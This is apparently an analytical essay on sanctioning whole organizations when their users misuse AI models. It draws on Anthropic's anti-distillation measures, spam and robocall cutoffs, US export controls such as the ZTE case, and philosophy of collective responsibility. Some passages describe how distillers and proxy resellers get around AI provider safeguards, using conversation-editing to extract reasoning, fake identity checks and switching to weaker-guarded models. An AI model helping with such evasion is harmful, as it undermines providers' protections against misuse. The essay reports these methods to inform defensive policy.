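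许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* describes how Anthropic closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. Anthropic also made accounts less useful to distillers. On several recent models, new API accounts can no longer edit the earlier parts of a conversation around Claude's reasoning, which had been a common way to extract that reasoning. A new filter blocks attempts to extract it, and accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its most accurate filters block.

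Anthropic hasn't separated the effects of these measures, so it's impossible to say how much the bans contributed. I suspect their share was minor, because bans alone achieved little between February and July, but the faster bans may well have mattered more than the earlier ones.

Some of these measures also burden legitimate customers. Developers can have good reasons to edit an earlier part of a conversation, but the restriction on doing so applies to every API account on the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains how developers can adapt their software. The filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, but a customer who sends 100,000 legitimate requests could still have nearly 100 blocked and be charged for them. These burdens are small, but they fall on far more people than the heavy burden of a cutoff does.

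Distillers can also switch to another model. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable before releasing a new model of its own. Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu's staff turned to an older Claude model and to another US company's best model because they considered the safeguards weaker. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic has therefore urged other providers and cloud platforms to adopt similar defenses. These companies may be reluctant because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing their business.

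### Spam after McColo

Older industries offer better measurements of what happens when an intermediary disappears. McColo was a web-hosting company in California whose customers included the operators of several of the world's largest botnets, networks of hijacked computers that send spam. The hijacked computers were in homes and offices around the world, but McColo hosted many of the servers that controlled them. On November 11, 2008, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off after the Washington Post journalist Brian Krebs presented evidence of this.

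Spam worldwide fell by roughly two-thirds almost overnight. It then rose gradually as spammers replaced the company, and by the second half of March 2009, around four months after the cutoff, Google's email-filtering service was measuring about as much spam as before.

That recovery was slow compared with those of AI proxies, probably because the botnets depended heavily on servers in one place. Four months without most of the world's spam was worth having. Later cutoffs did less. When a Latvian host called Real Host lost its connection in August 2009, the security company MessageLabs saw spam drop by more than a third, but the volume recovered within days. Botnet operators had presumably learned not to rely on a single host.

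### Blocking a telephone company's calls

Most illegal robocalls in the United States reach the public through small telephone companies that pass them on to larger ones. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, can order the larger companies to stop accepting the calls.

In July 2022, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered US phone companies to stop carrying robocalls that a car warranty operation was sending through eight small telephone companies. The FCC later said that such calls had fallen by 99%. After a similar order against a company called Urth Access that December, it reported an 88% monthly fall in robocalls about student loans.

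Neither fall was due to the FCC's order alone. Ohio sued the people behind the warranty calls in the same month as the first order. The student-loan callers were exploiting interest in a federal debt-relief program, and courts had blocked that program shortly before the second order. Still, a 99% fall is hard to explain without the order, and the fall lasted much longer than the one in spam after McColo.

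Total robocalls did not fall. The call-blocking company YouMail estimated that Americans received about 50 billion in 2022 and 55 billion in 2023. These totals include pharmacy reminders and other calls that people want, so we can't tell from them whether the warranty callers changed their script. Still, the estimates are evidence that the overall volume may not fall even when one campaign is almost completely stopped.

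In May 2023, the FCC issued its first order to block all calls from a telephone company. The company, One Eye, brought foreign calls into the United States, and the FCC regarded it as the continuation of an earlier business it had already warned. An AI provider faces the same difficulty when a banned proxy operator returns under a new company name.

### Cutting off the money

Sellers of counterfeit goods can replace a website in minutes, but they also need a bank that will accept card payments for them. For *Click Trajectories*, published in 2011, Kirill Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam and traced the payments. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods they studied.

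In *Priceless* (2012), Damon McCoy and colleagues followed up by studying what happened when brand owners used such test purchases to complain to Visa and Mastercard. The card networks pressured the seller's bank, which closed the seller's account. Finding another willing bank took time and money, and persistent complaints drove some programs selling pirated software out of business. Others began screening customers to keep out investigators, but lost genuine sales as a result.

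The card networks only had to make a bank choose between one bad merchant and its standing with Visa. Expelling the bank would have hurt all the honest shops that used it. A provider could treat a routing service the same way, by sending it the time and reference number of each forbidden request and expecting it to remove the customer responsible. The provider would cut off the service only if the service refused or kept failing to act.

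Card payments suit this approach unusually well because a test purchase reveals which bank is involved, whereas a request to an AI model that arrives through several proxies may not reveal any of them. A bank that loses access to Visa also can't return by opening 20,000 new accounts under false names, as a reseller of AI access might.

### The reseller's other customers

Cutting off a reseller can also cut off many customers who had no part in the misuse. Anthropic found one relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer used it to write a grant application on poxviruses, a family that includes smallpox, but Anthropic doesn't accuse the others of anything similar. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

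Customers of an unauthorized proxy have usually broken a rule themselves by getting around the restrictions on their country, so they can't expect much notice before losing access. Some may even be safer without a service that sells their conversations. But a proxy may also use stolen API keys to route its traffic through a legitimate company's account, and a provider that bans that company as part of the network punishes the victim of a theft.

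Customers of an authorized reseller have a much stronger claim to notice. If a provider cut off a routing service without warning, a small software company that used it properly might find its product broken and not know why. With two weeks' warning, the company could open an account directly with the provider or test another model. Testing another model should be fairly easy, since routing services exist to let customers switch between models.

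Before the FCC orders other companies to block all of a telephone company's calls, it gives that company at least 14 days to deal with the suspicious traffic and at least another 14 to answer a preliminary order. The other companies start blocking 30 days after the final order, and they must still let emergency calls through.

But offenders can also use the notice period to move their operations. A few days after McColo went offline, it briefly regained a connection through another network, and the operators of the Rustock botnet used those hours to move control of their hijacked computers to servers in Russia. A longer warning would have given every spammer at McColo the same chance.

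A provider can reduce this problem by treating the two groups differently. It could immediately block the requests it has flagged and stop the reseller from adding customers, while everyone else keeps access for two weeks. Customers who wanted to stay could verify their identity and move to a direct account. Most honest businesses could do this, though it would exclude some people who lack the right documents or live in a country where the provider doesn't sell. This approach also requires the reseller to cooperate by separating its customers' traffic, which a proxy service won't do.

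### When a cutoff lasts

A cutoff's effect lasts longest when the offender has few alternatives. Counterfeiters struggled because few banks would take their business, whereas spammers eventually found other hosts. Someone who distills Claude wants the best model available and has perhaps two or three alternatives, while someone who wants help writing fraudulent emails has dozens, including models that anyone can download and run without a provider. The biology platform in Anthropic's September account was already sending more permissive models the questions that Claude would refuse.

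Returning also has to be expensive for a reseller that has been cut off. Anthropic's identity checks on selected users help, but proxy operators use fake documents and, according to Uren, even recruit people in low-income countries to complete checks in person. Verification therefore makes accounts more expensive but not impossible to get. Checking the company behind a large account may do more to keep a reseller out, because a company check is harder to fake repeatedly than a check on one person.

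Coordination can make both conditions easier to meet. McColo went offline because both companies connecting it to the internet cut it off together, and the FCC's orders bind the whole US telephone industry. AI providers mostly act alone, so when a distiller spreads requests across OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, each company sees only a fragment of the campaign. CNAS wants providers, cloud platforms and routing services to share coded signs of suspicious activity, as technology companies already do with terrorist material. It says uncertainty about US antitrust and communications-privacy law is slowing this down, and asks the government to clarify that such sharing is legal. It also wants the government to sanction proxy operators.

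Sharing suspicions between providers would also make mistakes more harmful. Belo could have moved to OpenAI's coding agent when Anthropic wrongly cut it off. If Anthropic had shared its suspicion with every other provider, and they had acted on it, Belo might have had no provider left to use. Providers could limit the damage by treating another provider's report as a reason to check their own evidence, and by sending corrections to everyone who received the original report.

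## What does export control show about penalties on whole companies?

When Anthropic cut off Belo, Belo could have moved to another provider. A foreign company under a US export ban has fewer options, because the ban applies to every supplier at once. Export control therefore shows what a collective sanction can do when the target can't easily switch suppliers, though most of the evidence concerns chips and telecommunications equipment rather than AI models.

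### Two ways to cut off a company

The US Department of Commerce controls exports of commercial technology through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which maintains a list of foreign organizations called the Entity List. A supplier needs a license to send these organizations controlled goods, software or technology, and the government usually refuses to grant one. The list began in 1997 as a measure against the spread of nuclear weapons. By September 2025 it covered more than 3,400 organizations, according to the risk-data company Kharon.

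A committee of officials from several departments adds an organization to the list by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the organization has acted against US national security or foreign policy, or that there is a significant risk it will.

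A denial order is stricter than placement on the Entity List. It bars a company from taking part in any transaction covered by US export rules and bars everyone else from joining it in one, as the US Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018) explains. The company may not apply for a license, whereas suppliers of a company on the Entity List can.

Neither a listing nor a denial order separates the employees who broke the rules from their colleagues. A listing covers all of a company's departments, including branches that do business under another name. A denial order can also bind directors, employees and agents whenever they act for the company.

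### ZTE's unpunished employees

In March 2017, ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecommunications network equipment, agreed to $1.19 billion in US penalties for illegally supplying equipment to Iran and North Korea and covering it up. It admitted 380 violations. The company itself directed the scheme. Its legal department drafted a plan for evading the controls in 2011, and the chief executive approved it. In early 2016, a team of employees destroyed or altered records of the Iranian business, and each member faced a penalty of about $150,000 for revealing what the team was hiding.

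The settlement included a seven-year denial order, which the Commerce Department suspended on condition that ZTE obeyed the rules and told the truth. ZTE also promised to dismiss four senior employees and discipline 35 others, according to the law firm Akin Gump.

ZTE described this discipline in two letters to the government. In November 2016 it listed the steps it was taking, and in July 2017 it said it had carried them out against nine named employees, three of whom had belonged to the team that destroyed evidence. In February 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for each person's job title, pay and bonuses. ZTE then admitted that the letters were false. *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* records that ZTE sent the promised reprimands only about a month after the bureau's request. All but one of the employees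 concerned had received their 2016 bonuses.

ZTE asked for leniency and for time to investigate. It argued that it had no reason to risk a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid sending some letters and cutting some bonuses. Richard Majauskas, the official who decided the case, answered that ZTE had taken irrational risks before and that an investigation could not make its statements true. He could have limited the penalty to collecting a suspended fine of $300 million, but he doubted that this would reform a company that had already paid $892 million and kept lying. On April 15, 2018, he activated the full denial order.

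The theory of collective sanctions predicts that a company facing ruin will discipline its staff, so ZTE's failure to do so needs explaining. One possible explanation is that the managers who had to impose the discipline were close to the offenders, or were offenders themselves, while shareholders and other employees would bear most of the losses from a ban. The managers may also have expected nobody to check.

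The threat did have some effect. In a statement published by TelecomTV (2018), ZTE said it had spent more than $50 million on export compliance in 2017 and handed over more than 132,000 pages of documents. The company apparently found it easier to pay for a compliance program than to punish its own staff. An AI provider deciding whether to restore a customer's access should therefore ask for proof of the specific step that matters, such as a record that the customer closed the offender's account.

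### A ban that lasted 89 days

The ban stopped ZTE's business within weeks. On May 9, the company told investors that its "major operating activities" had ceased, as Meyer (2018) reported in *One of the World's Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations*. Four days later, President Trump announced that he was working with President Xi of China to get ZTE back into business, citing "Too many jobs in China lost". He acted against the advice of US law enforcement and intelligence officials, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018).

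In June, the government agreed to replace the ban with a new settlement (US Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche*, 2018).

| | 2017 settlement | 2018 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Money paid | $892 million | Another $1 billion |
| Money at risk if ZTE broke the terms | A suspended fine of $300 million | $400 million held in a US bank |
| Suspended denial order | Seven years | Ten years |
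| Changes of personnel | Four dismissals and discipline for 35 others | A new board and new senior leadership |
| Supervision | A monitor and six audit reports | In addition, a compliance team chosen by the department and answerable to it for ten years |

The department lifted the seven-year ban after 89 days, on July 13, once ZTE had paid, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018).

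The government had carried out its threat, but other companies could see that a ban severe enough to destroy a large employer might not last, because the target's own government would intervene. A threat deters only as much as the target believes it. Suppose an AI provider threatens a customer with a permanent ban that would cost it $10 million, but the customer sees only a 5% chance that the provider would impose it. The expected loss is $500,000. A week's suspension that would cost $1 million and seems 80% likely has an expected loss of $800,000, so it deters more than the ban. Hamdani and Klement's objection to ruinous penalties is separate, since it applies even when the firm fully believes the threat.

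The severity of the ban did give the government bargaining power, and in 2018 ZTE quickly accepted much harsher terms than those of 2017. The new terms also fitted the original failure better than the ban did, because they removed the leadership that had failed to discipline the offenders and put people inside the company who could check its claims. The $400 million was a more believable threat than another ban, since the department could take the money without stopping ZTE's business. However, the 2017 settlement had also included a penalty of this kind, and Majauskas had decided against using it because he thought it too weak.

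As a condition of restoring access, an AI provider can require a customer to send safety identifiers, name someone responsible for misuse and let the provider check its logs, though it can't replace the customer's board.

### Companies that belong to listed companies

Before September 29, 2025, the restrictions on a listed company did not apply to a legally separate subsidiary it set up abroad unless the government listed the subsidiary too. The Affiliates Rule, which took effect that day, automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed companies.

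The rule adds up the shares that different listed companies own in a firm. If one listed company owns 30% of a Malaysian electronics firm and another owns 20%, the rule covers the firm even if neither controls it. It also covers any foreign company that the Malaysian firm half owns. Suppliers have to work out who owns their customers, and they can be liable for an illegal shipment even if it was an honest mistake. If they can't tell what share of a customer belongs to listed companies, they have to find out or apply for a license before shipping.

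In *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, Koren and Spicher (2026) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies report an estimate that the rule added 20,000 companies in China alone. China retaliated, and after Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October, the United States suspended the rule for a year from November 10, six weeks after it took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027.

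The rule was a reasonable response to shell companies, but it also restricted thousands of businesses that nobody had accused of anything. China had more reason to object to that than to the listing of a single firm.

Anthropic similarly bans companies majority-owned by organizations headquartered in regions it doesn't serve. The owners' location is enough to trigger this ban, whereas the Affiliates Rule applies only if the government has judged the parent to be a threat and listed it.

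| Measure | Why a company is covered | How it can get out |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Its conduct, or the risk of future misconduct | A unanimous vote of the committee |
| Denial order | A violation of export rules | The order expires or the government ends it, as with ZTE |
| Affiliates Rule (suspended) | Listed companies own at least 50% of it | New owners, or an exclusion granted by the committee |
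| Anthropic's ownership ban | Companies based in unsupported regions own more than 50% of it | New owners |

The ownership thresholds differ slightly. Anthropic's ban would not cover a joint venture that is exactly half Chinese-owned, but the Affiliates Rule would cover one that is exactly half owned by a listed company.

A ban based on ownership gives a company no reason to police its members. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company could monitor every request its staff made and still not qualify for Claude. To get access, it would have to change owners or hide the existing ones, as MiniMax did when it ran its proxy service through a shell company. The ban may still prevent misuse by keeping risky organizations out.

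### Penalties for extracting AI models

Congress is considering whether to extend these penalties to companies that extract the abilities of US AI models through fraudulent accounts and proxies. On April 15, 2026, Representative Huizenga of Michigan introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0.

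Accounts differ on which department would be in charge because the bill changed. The original text gave the work to the State Department. On April 22 the committee adopted Huizenga's amendment moving the work to the Commerce Department, as the think tank IAPS explains in *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to identify the foreign companies that extract models and those that sell them access through fraudulent accounts. The department would publish the attackers' names online for up to five years. The Entity List committee would vote on whether to list the companies and any affiliates at least 50% owned by them, and the president could choose to freeze their US assets.

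As worded, the required vote covers only companies that carried out or helped with extraction after the department finished its first assessment. A laboratory named in that assessment could therefore avoid the vote by stopping. But the committee would have to vote within 210 days of the law's enactment. If the assessment took the full 180 days, only 30 days would remain to see whether anyone had stopped.

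The bill defines an attack broadly. The definition includes getting around access controls and using false credentials, but a company could also qualify just by breaking a provider's terms against training other models on its answers, so a private contract could determine who faces government sanctions. 何 (2026) reports in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* that critics object because such terms vary between companies and change often. They want the law to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to require a public summary of the evidence against each company. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) similarly argues that the government should punish large-scale fraud but not distillation itself, because every AI laboratory uses it.

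The request for public evidence seems especially reasonable because much of the evidence would come from the accused companies' competitors. Under the bill, the department could not publish a provider's confidential information without the provider's permission. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) describes the bill as an improvement in transparency, because Entity List decisions already rest on undisclosed and often classified evidence, and a regular report to Congress would make some of it public.

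Just Security also defends leaving the asset freeze to the president's discretion, because the president could withhold it if a laboratory stopped its campaign. ZTE's case supports this argument only in part. Discretion allowed the government to trade the ban for stricter supervision, but it also allowed the president to end the ban over his officials' objections.

The bill has not become law. Huizenga offered it in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, while the Senate's had cleared only a committee. Even if the House adopted the amendment, the Senate would still have to agree to it. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the federal government to pass the act.

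### Why DeepSeek isn't on the list

The US government can add an AI laboratory to the Entity List without a new law. The Entity List committee approved DeepSeek for listing in 2025, but the Commerce Department had not published the decision, according to a Reuters report that Malay Mail ran in June 2026, *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*. More than 100 other companies were waiting to be listed. Reuters' sources said Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, wanted to avoid escalating tensions with China.

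Distillation was probably not the main reason for the committee's decision, which came before Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek of it in February 2026. In 2025 a senior State Department official had told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence services and had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies.

Officials have threatened AI laboratories more openly since then. On July 21, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, as Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. According to Zhou, by mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese developer of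 open-weight models over distillation.

In late November, the government did add seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, but because of concerns about chips. Six belong to or are affiliated with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and the seventh is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the Commerce Department cited a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users, without saying that any had done so.

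A Chinese laboratory that followed these events could reasonably conclude that its chance of being listed depends more on trade talks than on its own conduct. The threat of listing would then give it little reason to change that conduct. AI providers could create a similar impression by suspending small customers quickly while sparing large ones.

### How well the list works

Companies on an export control list can change their names. The government listed Tenco Technology Company in 2019 for trying to buy US electronics for Iranian weapons. Tenco took a seemingly unrelated name in 2022 and another in 2024, and the government had to amend the listing each time.

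The list therefore needs constant updating. Koren and Spicher found that the government added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but none between October 2025 and late June 2026, the longest gap since 2008. They argue that a list loses value when it stops growing, because buyers keep moving to new intermediaries. Anthropic faces the same problem with proxy accounts, although it can ban an account within hours and doesn't have to consider the effect on trade relations.

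Some listed companies kept buying without disguising who they were. From September 2020 to September 2024, the German engineering company Bosch sold about $72 million of sensors and software to the Chinese technology company Huawei and its affiliates without the required licenses. Applied Materials, a US maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, shipped about $126 million of machinery to a listed company in China through South Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) lists penalties of $36 million for Bosch and $252 million for Applied Materials. Bosch, which had reported itself, paid half the value of its shipments, while Applied Materials paid twice the value, the legal maximum. The employees and executives responsible for the Applied Materials shipments no longer work there, so individuals also faced consequences in that case, unlike in ZTE's.

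Companies that can't buy advanced chips can also rent access to them through data centers in other countries. In November 2026, the bureau issued a rule on remote access because customers could get around the export restrictions this way.

These cases show how companies evade the list, but they don't measure how often listing a company works. When a listing prevents a sale, it leaves little trace. Researchers would need to compare purchases by listed companies with those of similar unlisted companies, before and after each listing, and include goods that arrived through intermediaries. An AI provider would most like to know whether the penalty led the company to start supervising its staff, but even a large fall in purchases would show only that the restriction made buying harder.

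### How a provider differs from a government

Governments can often get evidence that an AI provider can't. US and Singaporean officials inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed its chief executive. The Commerce Department could demand ZTE's bonus records because the settlement required the company to provide them. An AI provider can ask a customer for documents, but if the customer refuses, the provider can usually only withdraw its service. But the provider may see every request a customer makes, while officials rarely know how a buyer uses a chip after it leaves the factory.

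The government's decision binds every supplier of controlled US technology, whereas an AI provider controls access only to its own models. A provider's mistakes are therefore usually less damaging, so it can justify acting on weaker evidence. Nvidia, the chipmaker, stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The government listed the company 17 months later. But if a customer has built its whole product on one model, losing that provider could hurt it almost as much as a government ban.

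A government or a provider can cut off a company without first proving its case in court. In November 2026, a jury convicted Huawei of sanctions violations, fraud and conspiracy to steal trade secrets after a three-month trial, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026). By then Huawei had been on the Entity List for more than six years.

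The government followed a clearer procedure with ZTE than Anthropic did with Belo. A month before the ban, it notified ZTE which statements were false. It then considered ZTE's written reply and published a 14-page decision signed by the responsible official. Belo got no such notice and no comparable explanation.

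## Is it fair to the members who did nothing wrong?

Most of ZTE's employees presumably had nothing to do with the sales to Iran, but the US government's ban put their jobs at risk. The company had a chance to answer the accusations before the ban, and most of its employees did not. The usual objection to collective sanctions is that they hurt people like these, when a person should be penalized only for what that person did or could have prevented.

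The objection applies only to members who could not have prevented the misuse, such as a colleague who had never heard of the culprit. It doesn't cover a manager who deleted a provider's warnings unread, because that manager might have stopped the fraud despite not committing it.

### Blame and liability

*Collective Responsibility*, by the philosopher H. D. Lewis (1948), is a classic statement of the individualist view, written when people were debating whether all Germans shared the guilt for the Second World War. Lewis argued that nobody can be morally responsible for what another person does. If guilt could be shared, we could become worse people through someone else's choices, which Lewis thought "plainly preposterous". Even accomplices in a burglary are each guilty only of their own part. By this reasoning, the manager who deleted the warnings is to blame for deleting them, and only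 the fraudster is to blame for the fraud.

Yet Lewis accepted some collective penalties as a practical necessity. A teacher who can't find the culprits may punish the whole class, to deter them directly or to make their classmates deal with them. Lewis wanted teachers to do this as little as possible, partly because it leaves a sense of injustice.

Lewis's argument is therefore about blame, which is different from liability. Someone who is liable has to bear a loss, whether or not they deserve blame. A provider that cuts off 100 people over one person's crime need not think the other 99 are guilty, but it still has to explain why they should lose access.

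Joel Feinberg (1968), in an essay with the same title as Lewis's, asked when such liability could be fair. Normally, people have to pay for a harm only if their fault helped cause it, but the law makes exceptions. Someone who blasts rock with explosives must compensate injured bystanders even if the work was done carefully, and an employer must often pay for injuries that its employees cause. The blaster chose a risky activity, and the employer chooses whom to trust with dangerous work. Feinberg thought that in such cases liability, but never guilt, could pass from one person to another.

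Feinberg distinguished four ways in which a whole group might have to answer for a harm. The last column applies them to AI customers.

| Who is at fault | Feinberg's example | An AI customer |
|---|---|---|
| Only some members | Medieval English neighbors who all paid a fine if they failed to produce an offender | A firm loses access over one employee's secret fraud |
| Everyone, but only one person's fault does harm | Many people drink at parties and drive home too fast, and one hits a pedestrian | Everyone on a team stores API keys carelessly, and a thief finds one |
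| Everyone, because each contributes | Bank robbers, the friend who lent the gun and the getaway driver | Every employee works on the same scam |
| The group, but no particular member | Train passengers who could have overpowered a lone robber together | A university where nobody has the job of reading the provider's warnings |

Holding neighbors liable for each other is the hardest case to justify, since most of those held liable are not at fault. Feinberg nevertheless defended the medieval system because it prevented violence when professional policing was impossible, and because neighbors who worked in adjoining fields all day could watch each other. Feinberg concluded that compulsory policing of this kind is fair only if the group already has strong solidarity, professional policing isn't feasible, members know the rule in advance, and they have some control over the people they answer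 for.

A three-person startup might meet all these conditions, as long as the provider can't identify the offender itself. A company of 10,000 would probably fail most of them, because most of its employees don't know each other and can't see what the others type. Safety identifiers further weaken the case for collective sanctions by letting the provider do more of the policing.

Feinberg pointed out that people lose some privacy under individual responsibility, because the police need to know more about everyone. A provider that wants to sanction only individuals likewise has to tell its customers' users apart, and some customers don't want it to be able to.

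### When the organization itself is at fault

Sometimes the organization is more at fault than anyone in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* summarizes the philosopher Peter French's distinction between mere collections of people and organizations that persist as their members change. Organizations have procedures for making decisions, rules of conduct that they enforce, and roles that give people particular powers. French argues that such organizations can therefore be to blame in their own right.

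Suppose a provider sends three warnings to the address of an employee who has left the firm. Nobody there ignored the warnings, but the firm should have given the provider a working address, so it seems natural to blame the firm.

French adds that blaming an organization doesn't automatically mean blaming its members or clearing them. Either way, the staff lose the model when the provider suspends the firm. Feinberg noticed that whatever harms a group harms its members, so he generally required advance notice and some control even when the group itself was at fault.

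In *Holding Nations Responsible* (2004), the political philosopher David Miller imagines an employee-run firm that pollutes a river. A minority of the employees wanted cleaner technology but lost the vote. Miller thinks they should still help pay for the damage, because they benefited from the firm and had a fair chance to influence its decision.

This argument fits the partners of a law firm who voted against monitoring because it cost too much, but not their receptionist, who had no vote and gained little from the saving. Miller's example also concerns repairing damage, which somebody has to pay for, whereas taking away the receptionist's access to a model doesn't compensate any victim.

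It also matters whether members could leave. Jan Narveson, another philosopher the encyclopedia discusses, holds people most responsible for groups they can freely join and leave. An employee can resign, but it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to give up a salary over a colleague's prompts. A student halfway through a degree may find it even harder to leave.

Most philosophers who accept collective responsibility make an exception for members who openly opposed the wrongdoing. But when a whole organization is cut off, an employee who reported the misuse loses access along with everyone who kept quiet.

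### Is losing access a punishment?

A provider might reply that it isn't punishing anyone, because it is a private company that has stopped selling a service, and nobody has a right to its model. In *Reparative Justice*, the philosopher Erin Kelly argues that burdens lighter than criminal punishment may rest on weaker notions of fault, which gives this reply some support. Kelly is writing about making amends for wrongs, but the same reasoning suggests that a provider needs less justification for a week's suspension than a court does for a prison sentence.

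But withdrawing a benefit can still be a penalty. McGary (1986), in *Morality and Collective Liability*, observes that people often hold others liable by "withholding favors", and that this can coerce them much as legal sanctions do. Whether a cutoff is a penalty depends largely on what the provider is trying to achieve. JSTOR blocked all of MIT to keep its servers running, and the block would have served that purpose even if nobody at MIT had minded. A suspension meant to make a firm supervise its staff works only if the firm minds losing access, so the provider can't claim that it isn't a penalty.

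Whether a suspension is a light burden depends on the person. One employee may use a model to tidy up emails, while a blind colleague uses it to describe diagrams that nobody else has time to explain. Losing access would mildly annoy the first but could stop the second from working.

### Did the members agree to the risk?

A provider can also argue that it warned the customer in its terms that the customer might lose access. This argument has some merit, because organizations couldn't make lasting agreements if every new employee could reject them. Feinberg gives the example of a philosophy department that debated whether to pass a student and agreed only after two professors offered to supervise the student's dissertation. One then left and the other died. None of the remaining professors had promised anything, but the department had, and keeping its promise would have meant more work for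 one of them.

Staff who get access through their employer's contract can't expect better terms from the provider than their employer accepted. Their complaint may be against the employer, if it agreed to a risky contract and did nothing to control the risk. But the employer's agreement doesn't show that the staff agreed, since few of them will have read the terms and they can hardly refuse to use a tool that their job requires. The employer may have had little choice either, if every suitable provider offered similar terms.

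*Collective Guilt and Collective Punishment* (Fletcher, 2004) criticizes a much more extreme argument that prior warning justifies collective punishment. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz had proposed that Israel name a Palestinian village in advance and destroy houses there after the next terrorist attack. He argued that because everyone would know the policy, the destruction would be "entirely their own fault". Fletcher objects that this treats a whole people as one person and ignores the army's role in destroying the houses.

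An AI provider can make the same mistake in reasoning, though nothing it does is comparable in severity. Telling someone "Your colleague got you banned" leaves out that the provider chose to ban everyone. A warning gives people a chance to avoid a penalty only if they can influence the conduct that triggers the penalty.

### Is the organization paying for its own poor controls?

This defence is strongest when the sanctioned customer did nothing to prevent misuse. Miceli thinks people now accept group penalties mainly when the other members seem partly to blame. In a 1944 California case, *Ybarra v. Spangard*, a patient was injured during an operation and couldn't prove who had caused the injury. The court let the patient seek damages from several medical staff, who were themselves at fault for staying silent, since they presumably knew who was responsible but wouldn't testify against each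 other.

In Liptak's article, Daryl Levinson makes a similar point about collective sanctions in general. He doubts whether many of the people who bear them are "truly innocent", since someone who could have stopped or reported a crime may be little better than the person who committed it. This is a fair point about five colleagues who watched a sixth write phishing emails, but it doesn't apply to people who didn't know about the misuse.

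McGary offers a way to decide when ignorance is an excuse. A tour guide who lets a party drink from a contaminated stream is responsible even without knowing about the contamination, because guides should check. But a guide who tested the water and missed an extremely rare bacterium did all that anyone could reasonably ask. Similarly, a company that sends safety identifiers, answers warnings and removes offenders has done what could reasonably be asked of it. If an employee with a clean record still misuses the model once, poor controls can't be the reason for suspending the company.

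Even when the controls were poor, most of the staff didn't design them. McGary is more willing than Feinberg to hold members of loosely organized groups liable, but still says that administrative convenience can't justify holding people liable if they weren't at fault. By that standard, a provider can't justify suspending everyone just because identifying who was at fault would take too long.

### Does protecting victims outweigh the loss?

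Someone who might be poisoned has far more at stake than someone who might lose access to a chatbot. If a provider can't tell which of an organization's 100 accounts is asking how to make a nerve agent, it should suspend all of them while it finds out. The innocent users have little cause for complaint if the provider investigates quickly. But once it has found and blocked the offender, it no longer needs to keep the others out for anyone's safety. If it continues the suspension, it does so to pressure the organization.

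Fletcher rejects deterrence as a justification for collective punishment. Fletcher saw no evidence that violent reprisals in the West Bank had done much to deter terrorism, and argued that people become more united and more resentful when they consider a punishment unjust. In the US Navy, a whole crew may lose shore leave over a few sailors' misconduct, a practice that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes as bad for morale and mostly ineffective. These dangers are plausible, but neither source measures them, so we can't be sure how an AI customer would react.

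Unlike Lewis, Fletcher accepts that a group can be guilty, but denies that its guilt justifies punishing it. In the Book of Genesis, Joseph's brothers throw him into a pit and leave him to die. Years later they admit their guilt to one another, and the family eventually reconciles without punishment. More recently, South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission offered immunity in return for public confessions. By the same logic, if a firm admitted that its controls had failed and repaired them, the provider would not need to suspend it.

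Levinson replies that a collective sanction need not express blame, because its purpose is to use what members know about each other. Ancient Athenians seem to have taken a similarly practical view, since *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens* finds little evidence that their collective penalties reflected a belief in shared guilt.

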